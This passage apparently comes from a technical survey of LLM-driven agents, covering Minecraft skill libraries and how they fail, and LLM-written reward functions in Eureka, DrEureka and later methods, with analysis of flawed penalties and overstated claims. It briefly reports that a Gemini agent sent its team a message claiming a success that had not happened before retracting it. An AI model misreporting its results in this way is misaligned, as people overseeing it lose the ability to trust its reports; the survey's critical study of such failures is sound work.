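Faldor and colleagues gave the agents no skills but told them to build reusable tools, and the agents wrote 42 helper functions. One worked around a fault in Mineflayer's crafting function and appeared in 655 programs across all four agents. Another stopped code still running from programs that had timed out, and more than half of all programs referred to it. The study had no comparison team without helpers, so it is unknown how much this heavy reuse helped.

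A supplied library probably matters more to weaker models. Odyssey, another Minecraft agent, used a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. According to the review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), that model mostly failed to write working code for exploring the world when it had no library. The Gemini agents also started without a library, but they finished the game. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this.

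Voyager's library saved about 11 rounds per task in the new world, but building it also took rounds. If that took a full 160-round run, the savings would make up for it after about 15 such tasks. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, argues that results from different memory systems cannot be ranked unless the systems had the same opportunities to learn, faced the same tasks afterwards and used the same resources. Voyager, for example, explored freely before its test, while an agent called ExpeL learned from a set of training tasks and stored written advice alongside examples.

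The same review warns that a library's benefit isn't the sum of the benefits of its individual skills. If two stored programs can both make a pickaxe, removing either one does no harm, but removing both may do a great deal. A new skill can also do harm by pushing a better one out of the top five search results. Testing skills one at a time would miss both effects.

Comparing whole libraries still doesn't show whether an agent used the programs it retrieved. *Skill Following* (2026) tests this by running each task twice with the same prompt and random seed, once with a tool for searching a skill library and once without. Comparing the paired runs keeps differences in task difficulty from hiding a small effect. The tests cover programming and mathematics problems, with libraries of only nine and eight skills respectively, which are much easier to search than a library that has grown for months.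 In *SkillCraft* (2026), agents can save, fetch, list and run skills only through four commands, so the log records each attempt to reuse a skill and whether it worked.

### How libraries fail

Voyager adds a program to its library only if the program passes a check, so the library's quality depends on that check. The checking prompt includes the player's state after the program has run, but not before. In one of the prompt's worked examples, a piece of rotten flesh counts as proof that the player killed a zombie, so a player who already had some could pass without fighting. In another, a full hunger bar counts as proof of having eaten. The check can also reject programs that worked. Wang and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the player had killed a spider.

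A program can also pass once and still contain a bug. One example is `craftWoodenPlanks`, a stored skill that Wang and colleagues print. It looks for a log in the inventory, records the kind of wood and crafts the matching planks. If there is no log, it mines one but doesn't check the inventory again, so the kind of wood is still blank and the crafting step fails. The skill works for a player who already has a log, and one such run would be enough to get it into the library, where every later program that calls it inherits the bug.

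Another printed skill, for filling a bucket, reports that the bucket is full without checking. The Gemini agents had the same problem three years later, when one of their programs sent the team a message about a success that hadn't happened. The agent retracted the message two minutes later, explaining that it came from "an unguarded script branch".

Retrieval gets harder as a library grows. Voyager's search missed the correct program in 3.5% of samples even when it returned five results. *SkillLens* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which agents became unreliable when they searched large, messy collections or received skills that only partly fitted the task. A partly fitting skill can be worse than none if the agent runs it without noticing the mismatch.

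Skills can also stop working when the world or the software around them changes. `craftWoodenPlanks` lists seven kinds of wood. Minecraft added an eighth, cherry, in June 2023, so a player carrying only cherry logs would now get the message that it has no wood. *SkillOps* (2026) calls the build-up of such problems "skill technical debt", after the programmers' term for shortcuts that cause trouble later. It proposes a maintenance step that finds and repairs faulty skills before agents use the library, with almost no extra calls to a language model. But fixing one program can break others that depend on it. Fu and colleagues' survey *Code as Agent Harness* lists improvement without such regressions as an open problem.

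Storing a test with each program makes these faults easier to catch. Some robot systems also have skill libraries, including CaP-X, whose library has nine functions, and LRLL. LRLL stores each program with the instruction it carries out and code that checks for success, and it accepts only programs that pass in a simulator. Someone who later changes a primitive could rerun all those checks. Voyager's pseudocode saves only the program, so there is no stored test to rerun after the game changes.

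## How Eureka writes and improves reward functions

The programs in Code as Policies and Voyager act by calling functions that people wrote beforehand, such as `put_first_on_second` and `mineBlock`. No such function exists for twirling a pen with a five-fingered robot hand, and the finger movements are hard to program by hand. Reinforcement learning can find such movements by trial and error, but only with a good reward function. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write that function. The paper cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal.

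### The reward design problem

The simplest reward is 1 when the robot finishes the task and 0 otherwise. A network that starts with random movements may never finish the task, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for partial progress, but these can teach the wrong behavior, such as holding the block against the outside of the bowl.

This is why the problem involves two functions, the reward function $R$ and the fitness function $F$. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto drew this distinction in 2009. The task is to find

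$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big].$$

Here $M$ is the environment, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, and $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy produced by training in $M$ on the reward function $R$. The expectation is over randomness in training. Singh, Lewis and Barto tried every reward function in a small set, for instance giving a simulated agent different rewards for being hungry or thirsty. In Eureka, $\mathcal{R}$ contains any Python function that GPT-4 can write from the environment's variables, and PPO trains the policy.

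The reward affects $F$ only through a whole training run, so the only practical way to evaluate a reward is to train a policy on it. For a simulated hand that turns an object, $F$ is the number of consecutive target orientations the hand reaches to within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). For a running humanoid, $F$ is the distance gained at each step. GPT-4 receives the scores but not the code that computes them.

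### One round of the search

GPT-4 receives a short description of the task, general advice on writing rewards, and part of the simulator's source code. A script extracts the part that computes the robot's observations and leaves out any existing reward. This code shows GPT-4 which variables it can use, such as `fingertip_pos`. GPT-4 gets no example rewards for similar tasks. Each round has four steps.

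1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently. Some of them crash, but if each had an 80% chance of crashing, all 16 would do so only about 3% of the time. In practice, at least one reward ran in the first round on every task.
2. PPO trains a new network on each reward that runs.
3. Eureka scores the networks with $F$ and picks the reward whose network did best.
4. A script lists the values of $F$ and of every term in the winning reward at ten points during training. GPT-4 gets this list with the code and writes 16 revised versions.

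Each search lasts five rounds of 16 candidates, and Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task. That makes $16 \times 5 \times 5 = 400$ candidates per task, or 11,600 across the paper's 29 tasks. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

Eureka shows GPT-4 only the best reward function from the latest round, so if a round goes badly, the next one builds on a worse reward function than the search has already found. At the end, Eureka still returns the best reward function from all rounds. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) groups Eureka with four later methods that also fix their selection rule before the search begins, and proposes letting an agent decide which past attempts to build on.

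The list of values, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection, helps GPT-4 see why a reward did badly. The prompt explains that if a term barely changes during training, the network isn't managing to improve it, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. It should also shrink any term that is much larger than the rest. In one example, the reward for a running humanoid was $e^{v} + e^{h}$, where $v$ is forward speed and $h$ is the height of the torso. During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to 204, while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 changed the reward to

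$$e^{v/5} + e^{h/10} - e^{\lVert a \rVert/5},$$

where the last term charges for large motor commands $a$. At the same speed and height, the speed and height terms would now be about 2.9 and 1.1, so the ratio between them drops from roughly 60 to less than 3. The fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

### A reward function worked through with numbers

Ma and colleagues print a reward for turning an object in a simulated hand, along with GPT-4's changes to it. The revised version is

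$$R = 0.5\,e^{-30\delta} + 0.3\,e^{-10d} - 0.2\,p(\omega).$$

The first term rewards the right orientation. Simulators store orientations as quaternions, lists of four numbers. If $q$ is the object's quaternion and $g$ the target's, then $\delta = |q \cdot g - 1|/2$, and $q \cdot g$ equals $\cos(\theta/2)$ when the object still has to turn through an angle $\theta$. In the second term, $d$ is the distance in metres from the object to the nearest fingertip. The third depends on the object's speed of rotation $\omega$, in radians per second:

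$$p(\omega) = \begin{cases} e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)} & \text{if } \omega > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the object is 30 degrees from its target and the nearest fingertip is 5 cm away. Then $\delta \approx 0.017$, so the orientation term is $0.5 \times 0.60 = 0.30$. The distance term is $0.3 \times 0.61 = 0.18$. Together they come to 0.48, and the table shows how this total changes with speed.

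| Rotation speed $\omega$ | $p(\omega)$ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.482 |
| 0.51 | 0.951 | 0.292 |
| 1.00 | 0.082 | 0.465 |
| 3.00 | 0.000004 | 0.482 |

The code calls $p$ `angular_velocity_penalty`, but $p$ is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster. At 3 radians per second the deduction is less than a millionth, so a network can avoid the penalty by spinning the object quickly. To penalize speed, the function would need a term that grows with $\omega$, such as $\omega - 0.5$.

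GPT-4 repeated this mistake in another printed example. It added a penalty of the same form, with a threshold of 5, and explained that the penalty discouraged large angular velocities. The fitness score rose anyway, from 9.29 to 10.43. Eureka selects for a high $F$ and doesn't check whether a term does what GPT-4 says it does. A working penalty might have lowered the score, since a hand that turns the object slowly reaches fewer targets. The increase could also be luck, because each candidate was trained only once.

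The orientation term has a less visible flaw. A quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation, so a perfectly aligned object can have $q \cdot g = -1$. In that case $\delta = 1$, and the term gives almost no reward for the correct orientation.

GPT-4's revision fixed one serious mistake. The earlier reward function added $d$ itself, the distance between the fingertips and the object, so it would have rewarded the hand for keeping its fingertips away from the object.

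### Language to Rewards as the baseline

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with L2R, an earlier system from *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023), in which a language model builds rewards from a fixed set of terms that people have written. GPT-4 first fills in a template that describes the desired motion in English. Given a second prompt, it then turns the description into calls to those terms. To set the height $h$ of a robot's body, for example, GPT-4 chooses a target $\psi$ and a weight $w$, and the reward is $-w\lVert h - \psi\rVert$.

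L2R plans movements with software called MuJoCo MPC instead of training a network. The software uses a simulator to find the next few movements that would earn the most reward, starts carrying them out, and then plans again. The user sees the motion almost immediately and can correct it in words. L2R reliably handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks with a four-legged robot and a robot arm with a hand, compared with 50% for a version of Code as Policies that called fixed primitives. Yu and colleagues chose those primitives themselves, and a richer set might have narrowed the gap.

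To compare Eureka with L2R, Ma and colleagues had to rebuild L2R. They wrote new templates and reward terms, modelled where possible on the human experts' rewards, and replaced the planner with PPO. One L2R reward for the running humanoid had just three calls, which set a torso height, a speed and a direction, and it did no better than training on $F$ directly. The rebuilt L2R matched the human rewards on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but fell far behind on complex robots, even compared with Eureka's first round, when both had written the same number of rewards. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that L2R's performance depends heavily on how much work people put into its templates and terms. The result is good evidence that free-form rewards can do more than rewards built from these templates and terms, but it's weaker evidence about L2R with its own planner.

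### Results on 29 simulated tasks

Nine of the 29 tasks come with the Isaac Gym simulator and range from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. The other 20, from a benchmark called Dexterity, have a pair of robot hands throw objects, open doors or pour from a kettle. Every task came with a reward written by the researchers who designed it, which served as the human baseline. The benchmarks were released around or after GPT-4's training data cutoff, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised their rewards.

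According to the paper's abstract, Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks. In the detailed results, it matched or beat them on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the abstract's figure seems to include ties.

The abstract also gives an average improvement of 52%, based on the score

$$\frac{F_{\text{Eureka}} - F_{\text{sparse}}}{\lvert F_{\text{human}} - F_{\text{sparse}}\rvert},$$

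where $F_{\text{sparse}}$ is the fitness of a network trained on $F$ alone. A score of 1 means that Eureka matched the human reward. If training on $F$ alone reached 10 and the human reward reached 50, a score of 1.52 would mean that Eureka reached about 71. Some scores were extreme, such as 11.98 for one reward for opening a cabinet, so Ma and colleagues limited each task to between 0 and 3 before averaging. With 29 tasks, each one at the upper limit adds about 7 percentage points to the average improvement. Seven or eight such tasks, with ties on all the rest, would be enough to produce 52%. The average therefore says little about the improvement on a typical task.

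Eureka can also improve reward functions written by people. On the kettle task, the human reward led to success 11% of the time. Starting from that code, GPT-4 rescaled the distances between fingers and handles and gave more weight to bringing the spout to the bucket, and success rose to 91% after one round. On every task where Ma and colleagues tried this, starting from the human reward worked better than using that reward unchanged or running Eureka's usual method. They suggest that experts generally know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a formula.

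### Which parts of the search matter

When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, without the values of the separate reward terms, the average score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses for more complex robots. They found that two rounds of 16 candidates beat a single round of 32, and concluded that this evolutionary search was "indispensable" to Eureka's final performance.

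Later experiments with a stronger model give less support to both findings. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* re-ran Eureka and five other methods with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. It also switched 30 design choices on and off across nine tasks, and only four clearly helped. Summarising the feedback was one of the four, but reporting each reward term separately and including the environment's source code were not. With a budget of 16 candidates, Eureka showed no visible difference on seven of ten tasks between producing them all at once and producing them over several rounds. On three harder tasks, several rounds worked better.

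The results probably differ because Opus 5 writes much better first drafts than GPT-4 did in 2023, which leaves less to fix. The tasks also differed, and most methods could solve many of the newer ones. But trying several candidates still matters. In one round of eight reward functions for pressing a button, all eight ran without errors, but the success rates of the policies trained on them ranged from 0% to 89%.

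Eureka's practice of keeping only one winner may also be a weakness. In the same comparison, a method that maintains a population of reward functions did better than Eureka overall, but no other system consistently beat the rest.

### Are the rewards new?

Ma and colleagues measured how closely the values of Eureka's rewards correlated with those of human-written rewards throughout training. The correlations were mostly weak and tended to be weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative even though Eureka's reward worked much better, and the researchers took this as a sign that Eureka can discover new principles of reward design.

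One of the Eureka paper's own examples suggests a less impressive explanation. The example is a reward for turning an object, which had a correlation of −0.26 and a score of 1.45. The code computes $s = q \cdot g$ and labels it a distance, although $s$ is 1 when the object is aligned. It then sets $m$ to the smaller of $s$ and $1 - s$ and returns a reward of $e^{-0.5m}$. An object that is perfectly aligned and one that is half a turn away therefore both receive a reward of 1. The highest reward, about 1.65, comes at $s = -1$, which is also the correct orientation because the quaternions $q$ and $-q$ represent the same rotation. The reward may well have worked because this property of quaternions happened to offset the error in the code.

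Weak correlation can also result from differences that don't affect behaviour. Two rewards can pay for progress in different ways and still make the same policy optimal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used a measure called EPIC distance, which removes many such differences before computing a correlation $\rho$:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}.$$

On ten tasks with a robot arm, Eureka's rewards were at a distance of about 0.2 from the benchmark's own, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. Random rewards were at 0.65, a correlation of about 0.16. On four simpler tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop, the methods' distances were between 0.3 and 0.45. These measurements used situations that a competent policy encounters, whereas Ma and colleagues included the clumsy early stages of training, so the two results don't contradict each other. But these measurements make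 it harder to argue from weak correlation alone that the rewards contain new ideas. The rewards didn't get closer to the benchmark's over five rounds, and being closer didn't predict a better score.

### Pen spinning

The paper's best-known demonstration is a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen. Ma and colleagues had Eureka write a reward for turning the pen to random target orientations and trained a network with it. They then trained the same network further with the same reward, but replaced the random targets with a fixed, repeating sequence of orientations that make up a spin. Each time the pen reached one target, the next one appeared.

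The resulting network spun the pen for many cycles in a row. A network that had only practised random orientations couldn't complete a single cycle, and neither could one trained on the spin from the start. Eureka's reward therefore needed staged training to work, and people designed the stages and chose the sequence of targets. NVIDIA, where several of the researchers worked, announced that the hand could spin a pen "as well as a human can", but the paper doesn't compare the hand with people.

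### How far "human-level" holds

The paper's title describes Eureka as "human-level reward design". GPT-4's first reward functions were on average worse than the human-written ones, and Eureka surpassed the human-written ones only after further rounds. The claim therefore applies to GPT-4 combined with a large search, and people provided an important part of that search.

People wrote the fitness function $F$ for every task, and Eureka used it to score every candidate. $F$ can matter more than the task description. For example, the official description of DoorOpenInward says that the robot has to close an open door, but $F$ counts a success when the door-handle distance is above a threshold, which presumably means that the door is open. A search that keeps checking $F$ can recover from a misleading description, but only if someone has written $F$ correctly.

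A new task usually has no fitness function. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) notes that the original Eureka relied on existing environments and fitness functions. In its Eureka-style test, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first had to build both. Other systems have a model judge images of the robot instead. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, one of these systems ranked above almost every method that used the true score. However, such judges can miss things that are hard to see, such as how firmly a robot is pressing.

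The amount of searching was also unequal. Eureka's result is the best of about 400 candidates, while the human baseline is a single published reward whose designers tried an unknown number of versions. Ma and colleagues retrained each final reward five times, as they did for the human rewards, which removes much of the luck in picking a winner from single training runs. But they reported the best of the five searches, so someone who runs only one search will probably get a somewhat worse result.

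The benchmarks' designers had tuned the PPO settings to work well with their own rewards, and Ma and colleagues left those settings unchanged when testing Eureka. Eureka's rewards might have done better with settings tuned for them.

On most of the 29 tasks, a general-purpose language model, using a fitness function and a few hundred training runs, produced a reward function at least as good as the expert's without any human editing.

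### The program is readable, but the policy is a network

On the hand task, the trained policy is a neural network that turns 211 numbers describing the hand and the object into 20 motor commands. The reward shows what the network earned points for, but not how it holds the object or what it will do if the object slips, and even the reward is easy to misread, as the reversed penalty shows. Ma and colleagues also let people watch a trained policy and type corrections, so they can catch unwanted behaviour that $F$ misses.

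*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) contrasts Eureka with a method in which model-written code controls the robot directly. Testing a revision with this method takes one attempt at the task, whereas Eureka needs a full training run with thousands of network updates. People can also inspect the code that controls the robot. However, the method has lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from large amounts of reinforcement learning.

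## Whether written rewards work on real robots and say what was meant

Almost all of Eureka's results came from simulators. In simulation, a network can learn movements that depend on quirks of the simulated physics or that would burn out a real motor, so a high score doesn't guarantee a working robot. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to real hardware. GPT-4 again wrote the rewards, and this time it also chose how to vary the simulator's physics during training.

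### Asking for a safe reward

DrEureka first changes the prompt. One task was to make a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, run at 2 metres per second. The prompt added that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady. It asked for a level torso about 0.34 metres off the ground, and for smooth leg movements within the joints' limits. The usual Eureka search then produced a reward that multiplies five terms:

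$$R = e^{-|v-2|}\; e^{-5|h-0.34|}\; e^{-5\lVert g-g_0\rVert}\; L\; e^{-0.1\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert}.$$

Here $v$ is forward speed, $h$ is the height of the torso, and $\lVert g-g_0\rVert$ measures its tilt. $L$ is 0 if any joint is past its limit and 1 otherwise. The last term shrinks when the motor commands, $a$, change abruptly.

Because the terms multiply, speed can't make up for bad posture. A robot that runs at exactly 2 m/s with its torso 20 cm too low gets at most $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, while one with perfect posture at 1.7 m/s can get $e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$. The human-written reward for this robot adds up 12 terms, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another.

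When the team left the safety sentences out of the prompt, the search ended with a different formula, in which $\omega$ is the rotation speed of the body:

$$R = e^{-(v-2)^2/2} - 0.25\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert - 0.25\lVert\omega\rVert.$$

The team compared the two rewards without varying the physics. In simulation, the robot trained with the less safe reward was faster, at 1.83 m/s against 1.70, but it moved with three feet and its hip dragging along the ground. On the real track, it fell on its face at the starting line, while the robot trained with the safer reward averaged 1.21 m/s.

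Before training, a reader could have seen that the second formula has no term for torso height, tilt or contact between the body and the floor. But it took a training run to discover that the robot would drag its hip, because that depended on which movements happened to be fast in the simulator.

The safety prompts also contained much expert knowledge. A person supplied the height of 0.34 metres. The prompt for a robot hand task set a low target speed because the simulator measured fast rotation badly, and the prompt for a balancing task gave GPT-4 a suitable scale for penalising motor torque. The paper describes the pipeline as working without human intervention, but someone must first write such a prompt.

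### Choosing the physics

Engineers rarely know the exact friction of a floor or the strength of a worn motor. They often vary these values in the simulator so that the network learns to cope with a range of them, a method called domain randomisation. The real values may fall outside the range if it is too narrow, but if it is too wide, the network may learn badly or use far too much force.

DrEureka chooses the ranges in two steps. It takes the network trained under default physics and tests it while changing one parameter at a time. The smallest and largest values at which the robot still does the task become the bounds. GPT-4 then receives the bounds, decides which parameters to vary and by how much, and explains its choices. These are some of the values for the running task:

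| Parameter | Range tested | Workable range | One choice by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Change in gravity (m/s²) | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

In GPT-4's explanation, the small changes in gravity stand in for slight slopes. GPT-4 set a moderate range of friction to cover surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt.

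Testing one parameter at a time doesn't show whether the robot can handle a slippery floor and a heavy load together, but the bounds it produced were essential. When GPT-4 chose ranges without them, 15 of the 16 resulting networks moved in jerky, dangerous ways, often tripping the motors' power protection, and the average speed was 0.09 m/s. GPT-4's choices within the bounds also mattered. Its ranges gave an average of 1.66 m/s, compared with 0.98 m/s for ranges picked at random within the bounds and 1.43 m/s for the full workable ranges.

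The method cannot pick the best set of ranges in simulation, because each network trains under different physics. GPT-4 wrote 16 sets for each task, and the team tried all of them on the real robot.

### Results against human designs

The human designs in this table are rewards and ranges that other researchers had developed for the same robots. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Measure on the real robot | Human design | DrEureka, average | DrEureka, best |
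|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped: speed (m/s) | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 1.83 ± 0.07 |
| Quadruped: distance on a 5 m track (m) | 4.17 ± 1.57 | 4.64 ± 0.78 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |
| Hand: cube rotation in 20 s (radians) | 3.24 ± 1.66 | 4.67 ± 3.55 | 9.39 ± 4.15 |
| Hand: time before dropping the cube (s) | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 16.3 ± 6.3 | 20.0 ± 0.0 |

The last column favors DrEureka, because the team picked the best of 16 policies using the same real-world tests that it then reported. The averages are a fairer comparison. On average, DrEureka's quadruped was 26% faster than the human design, and its hand turned the cube 44% further but sometimes dropped it, which the human design never did. In the introduction, Ma and colleagues write that the best hand policy made nearly 300% more rotations, but its 9.39 radians is 2.9 times the human design's 3.24, or 190% more.

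The team trained three networks for each set of ranges but did not report how many real runs each one made. The results suggest very few. For example, one variant's distance was 4.83 ± 0.29 metres, which is what three runs of 5, 5 and 4.5 metres would give. The human design's speed varied by more than the difference between its average and DrEureka's, so luck could explain part of that difference. The human-designed network had also learned to run at many speeds, while DrEureka's had practised only at 2 m/s. Ma and colleagues put little weight on the ranking. They wanted to know whether a language model could produce a usable design for tasks that experts had already worked on, and it did.

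The improvement on the quadruped probably came more from the physics ranges than from the reward. With DrEureka's reward and the human-designed ranges, the robot ran at 1.35 m/s, almost the same speed as with the fully human design. DrEureka's best policy also matched or beat the human design on artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on the robot's feet.

For the last task, the quadruped had to balance and walk on a yoga ball, with no earlier design to copy. In the lab, it stayed on for an average of 15.4 seconds, on a loose leash that a person held level so it wouldn't support the robot. The simulated average was shorter, at 10.7 seconds, because the simulator kept varying the physics and pushing the robot. The simulator also treated the ball as rigid, so the network hadn't trained on a soft one. Outdoors, with a limit on its speed, the robot kept going for more than four minutes.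 The number of attempts is unknown, so it's hard to tell how reliable the robot was.

### People preferred the slower runner

A reward can also work as designed and still produce behaviour that people dislike. In the original Eureka paper, Ma and colleagues tested this with a simulated humanoid learning to run. A person watched the trained policy and typed comments in everyday language, which replaced the automatic feedback. GPT-4 wrote one new reward after each comment.

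At one point the person saw the humanoid hopping on one foot and asked for upright running. GPT-4 added a penalty for using the legs unevenly but dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, meant to prevent a "duck walk". The person noticed and asked GPT-4 to restore the dropped penalty.

A reader could tell from the code that the penalty was missing, but not that the robot would hop, because the reward at that stage already had a term meant to discourage jumping. In the revised code, at least, this term could hardly have worked. It adds up readings from all the simulated robots and subtracts the total from every robot's reward, so a robot that jumps loses no more than one that doesn't. The comment above the line describes it as a penalty for jumping, so a reader who trusted the comment would have missed the problem.

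Twenty students who had no part in the research then watched two videos in random order. Fifteen preferred the humanoid trained with human comments, and five preferred the one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. If people were equally likely to prefer either one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But all the students judged the same pair of videos, so the study doesn't show how well another person's comments would work.

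The humanoid that most people preferred scored 5.58 for speed, against 7.53 for the other. Eureka's automatic search would have rejected it, because the fitness function for this task measures forward speed. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues take a similar approach that requires less from people. People compare videos of trained policies, and a language model uses their preferences to rewrite the reward.

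### The package that arrived by air

A robot can behave in unwanted ways even when its task has a definite end point. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) set a simulated humanoid the task of walking to a package, standing behind it and pushing it to a target while keeping contact. When they ran Eureka on this task with OpenAI's GPT-5 writing the rewards, the humanoid threw the package instead.

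The benchmark counted this as a success because the package reached the target. Eureka's feedback is purely numerical, so it gave GPT-5 no clear sign that anything was wrong. The benchmark has no rule against throwing. It came without written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote the one about contact and pushing.

Their own system, Reward Design Agent (RDA), has GPT-5 break the instruction into subtasks, watch videos of the trained policy and score each subtask from 0 to 1. GPT-5 then revises the reward to fix what it saw. One of RDA's early rewards also went wrong, as the humanoid leaned its torso against the box and shoved it along. That reward averaged the contact of the two hands, and it paid for moving the box forward whether or not the hands were touching it. GPT-5 noticed the weak hand contact and added

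$$c = \min(c_{\text{left}},\, c_{\text{right}}),$$

then multiplied both the contact reward and the forward reward by $c$. Suppose the left hand touches the box firmly, for a contact value of 1, and the right hand doesn't touch it at all. The old formula pays half the contact reward and all of the forward reward. The new one pays neither.

A careful reader of the old code could have seen that pushing without hands would earn reward, but would have found it much harder to guess that the network would make the robot push mostly with its torso.

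Lee and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate videos for how well the behaviour matched the instruction, and converted the ratings to an alignment score from 0 to 1. On the package task, RDA's success rate reached 100% early in the search, when its alignment score was only 0.30. The score later rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the benchmark's human-written reward. Over four whole-body tasks, RDA's alignment score averaged 0.70 and Eureka's 0.47, though Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. The difference in alignment was small on 12 simpler tabletop tasks, where RDA scored 0.95 and Eureka 0.87.

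No people rated the videos. One OpenAI model guided the search and another did the rating, so the two may make the same mistakes, which would favour RDA. But video analysis does seem to help. In a test on two tasks, adding it to a version of Eureka raised the alignment score from 0.35 to 0.82 and the success rate, which doesn't depend on GPT-4.1's ratings, from 55% to 83%.

### Keeping the parts that work

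Other methods change how people contribute or how the reward code is built. Text2Reward gives a language model a compact description of the environment and revises the reward code after human feedback. REvolve combines human feedback with an evolutionary search. R* searches for the reward's structure by exchanging pieces of code between candidates, and separately tunes the reward's numerical parameters using preferences.

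When GPT-4 dropped the penalty for a low torso, it showed a weakness of rewriting a whole reward function in every round, since a useful term can disappear by accident. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, keep the terms in a permanent pool and build each reward as a weighted sum,

$$R(s,a) = \sum_k w_k\, m_k(s,a),$$

where each $m_k$ is a named module with its own description. The model can add, delete, modify or rewrite single modules. If every new version does clearly worse than the best so far, the system goes back to the previous pool.

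The weights $w_k$ depend partly on the language model's judgement and partly on how closely each module's value followed the robot's performance during training. The second measure can credit the wrong module. For example, a humanoid's torso rises as it learns to stand, so the value of a torso-height module would follow performance even if a different module caused the improvement. Over 17 simulated tasks, MLREF beat Eureka and a tree-search method called RF-Agent by 25.2% on locomotion and 6.6% on manipulation. The test did not include R*.

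Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tries to find doubtful terms before spending time on training. Each term $R_i$ gets an uncertainty score

$$U(R_i) = 1 - \max(S_{\text{text}}, S_{\text{semantic}}),$$

where the two $S$ values measure how similar its code is to other reward terms in wording and in meaning. The language model rewrites terms with high scores, and a separate search tunes the numbers in each one. On the 29 tasks from the Eureka paper, Mo reports better performance than the baselines with less evaluation. But similarity is a weak sign of correctness. A penalty with its sign reversed can look almost identical to a correct one, and it would then get a low uncertainty score.

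### Rewarding progress stage by stage

Long tasks make it harder to write one formula for everything. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, have a model split the task into stages and write a function $\Phi(s)$ that measures overall progress in state $s$. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + b\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{success}],$$

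where $b$ is a bonus for finishing. When the progress terms are added up over an attempt of $T$ steps, everything in the middle cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The starting value $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't depend on the policy, and $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks towards zero in a long attempt. The progress terms can therefore guide learning without changing which policy is best.

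This removes the loophole in the red block example, where a network could keep earning reward by holding the block against the outside of the bowl. If that position has a progress value of 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, staying there earns $0.99 \times 0.8 - 0.8 = -0.008$ per step.

The method reached nearly 100% success on two hard simulated tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright. Earlier methods, including Text2Reward, stayed below 15% on both. Zhang and colleagues highlight these tasks to show their method's advantage, so the gap on a typical task is probably smaller.

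The mathematical guarantee covers only the written success condition. If that condition checks only where the package ends up, throwing the package is still allowed. Throwing it may even be the best policy, because $\gamma$ makes an early bonus worth more than a late one.

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deals with some of these omissions by training stages together in Craftax, a simpler game in the style of Minecraft. A language model describes what each skill requires and achieves, and writes the skill's reward and end condition. A separate network learns each skill. When a skill first succeeds, the model compares its description with what happened in the game and corrects any mistakes, such as the wrong amount of iron for a pickaxe.

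The reward for collecting iron has no term for the player's health, so a network trained on that skill alone might rush past a monster and arrive nearly dead. In SCALAR, each network is also rewarded for how well later skills go. A player with little health tends to fail at the next task, so the iron-collecting network learns to be more careful. The full system collected a diamond in 88.2% of games, 1.9 times the rate of the best baseline. The corrections can begin only after a skill has succeeded at least once, so they cannot fix a mistake that prevents every success.

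## CaP-X and CodeActionBench, which test how much the model does by itself

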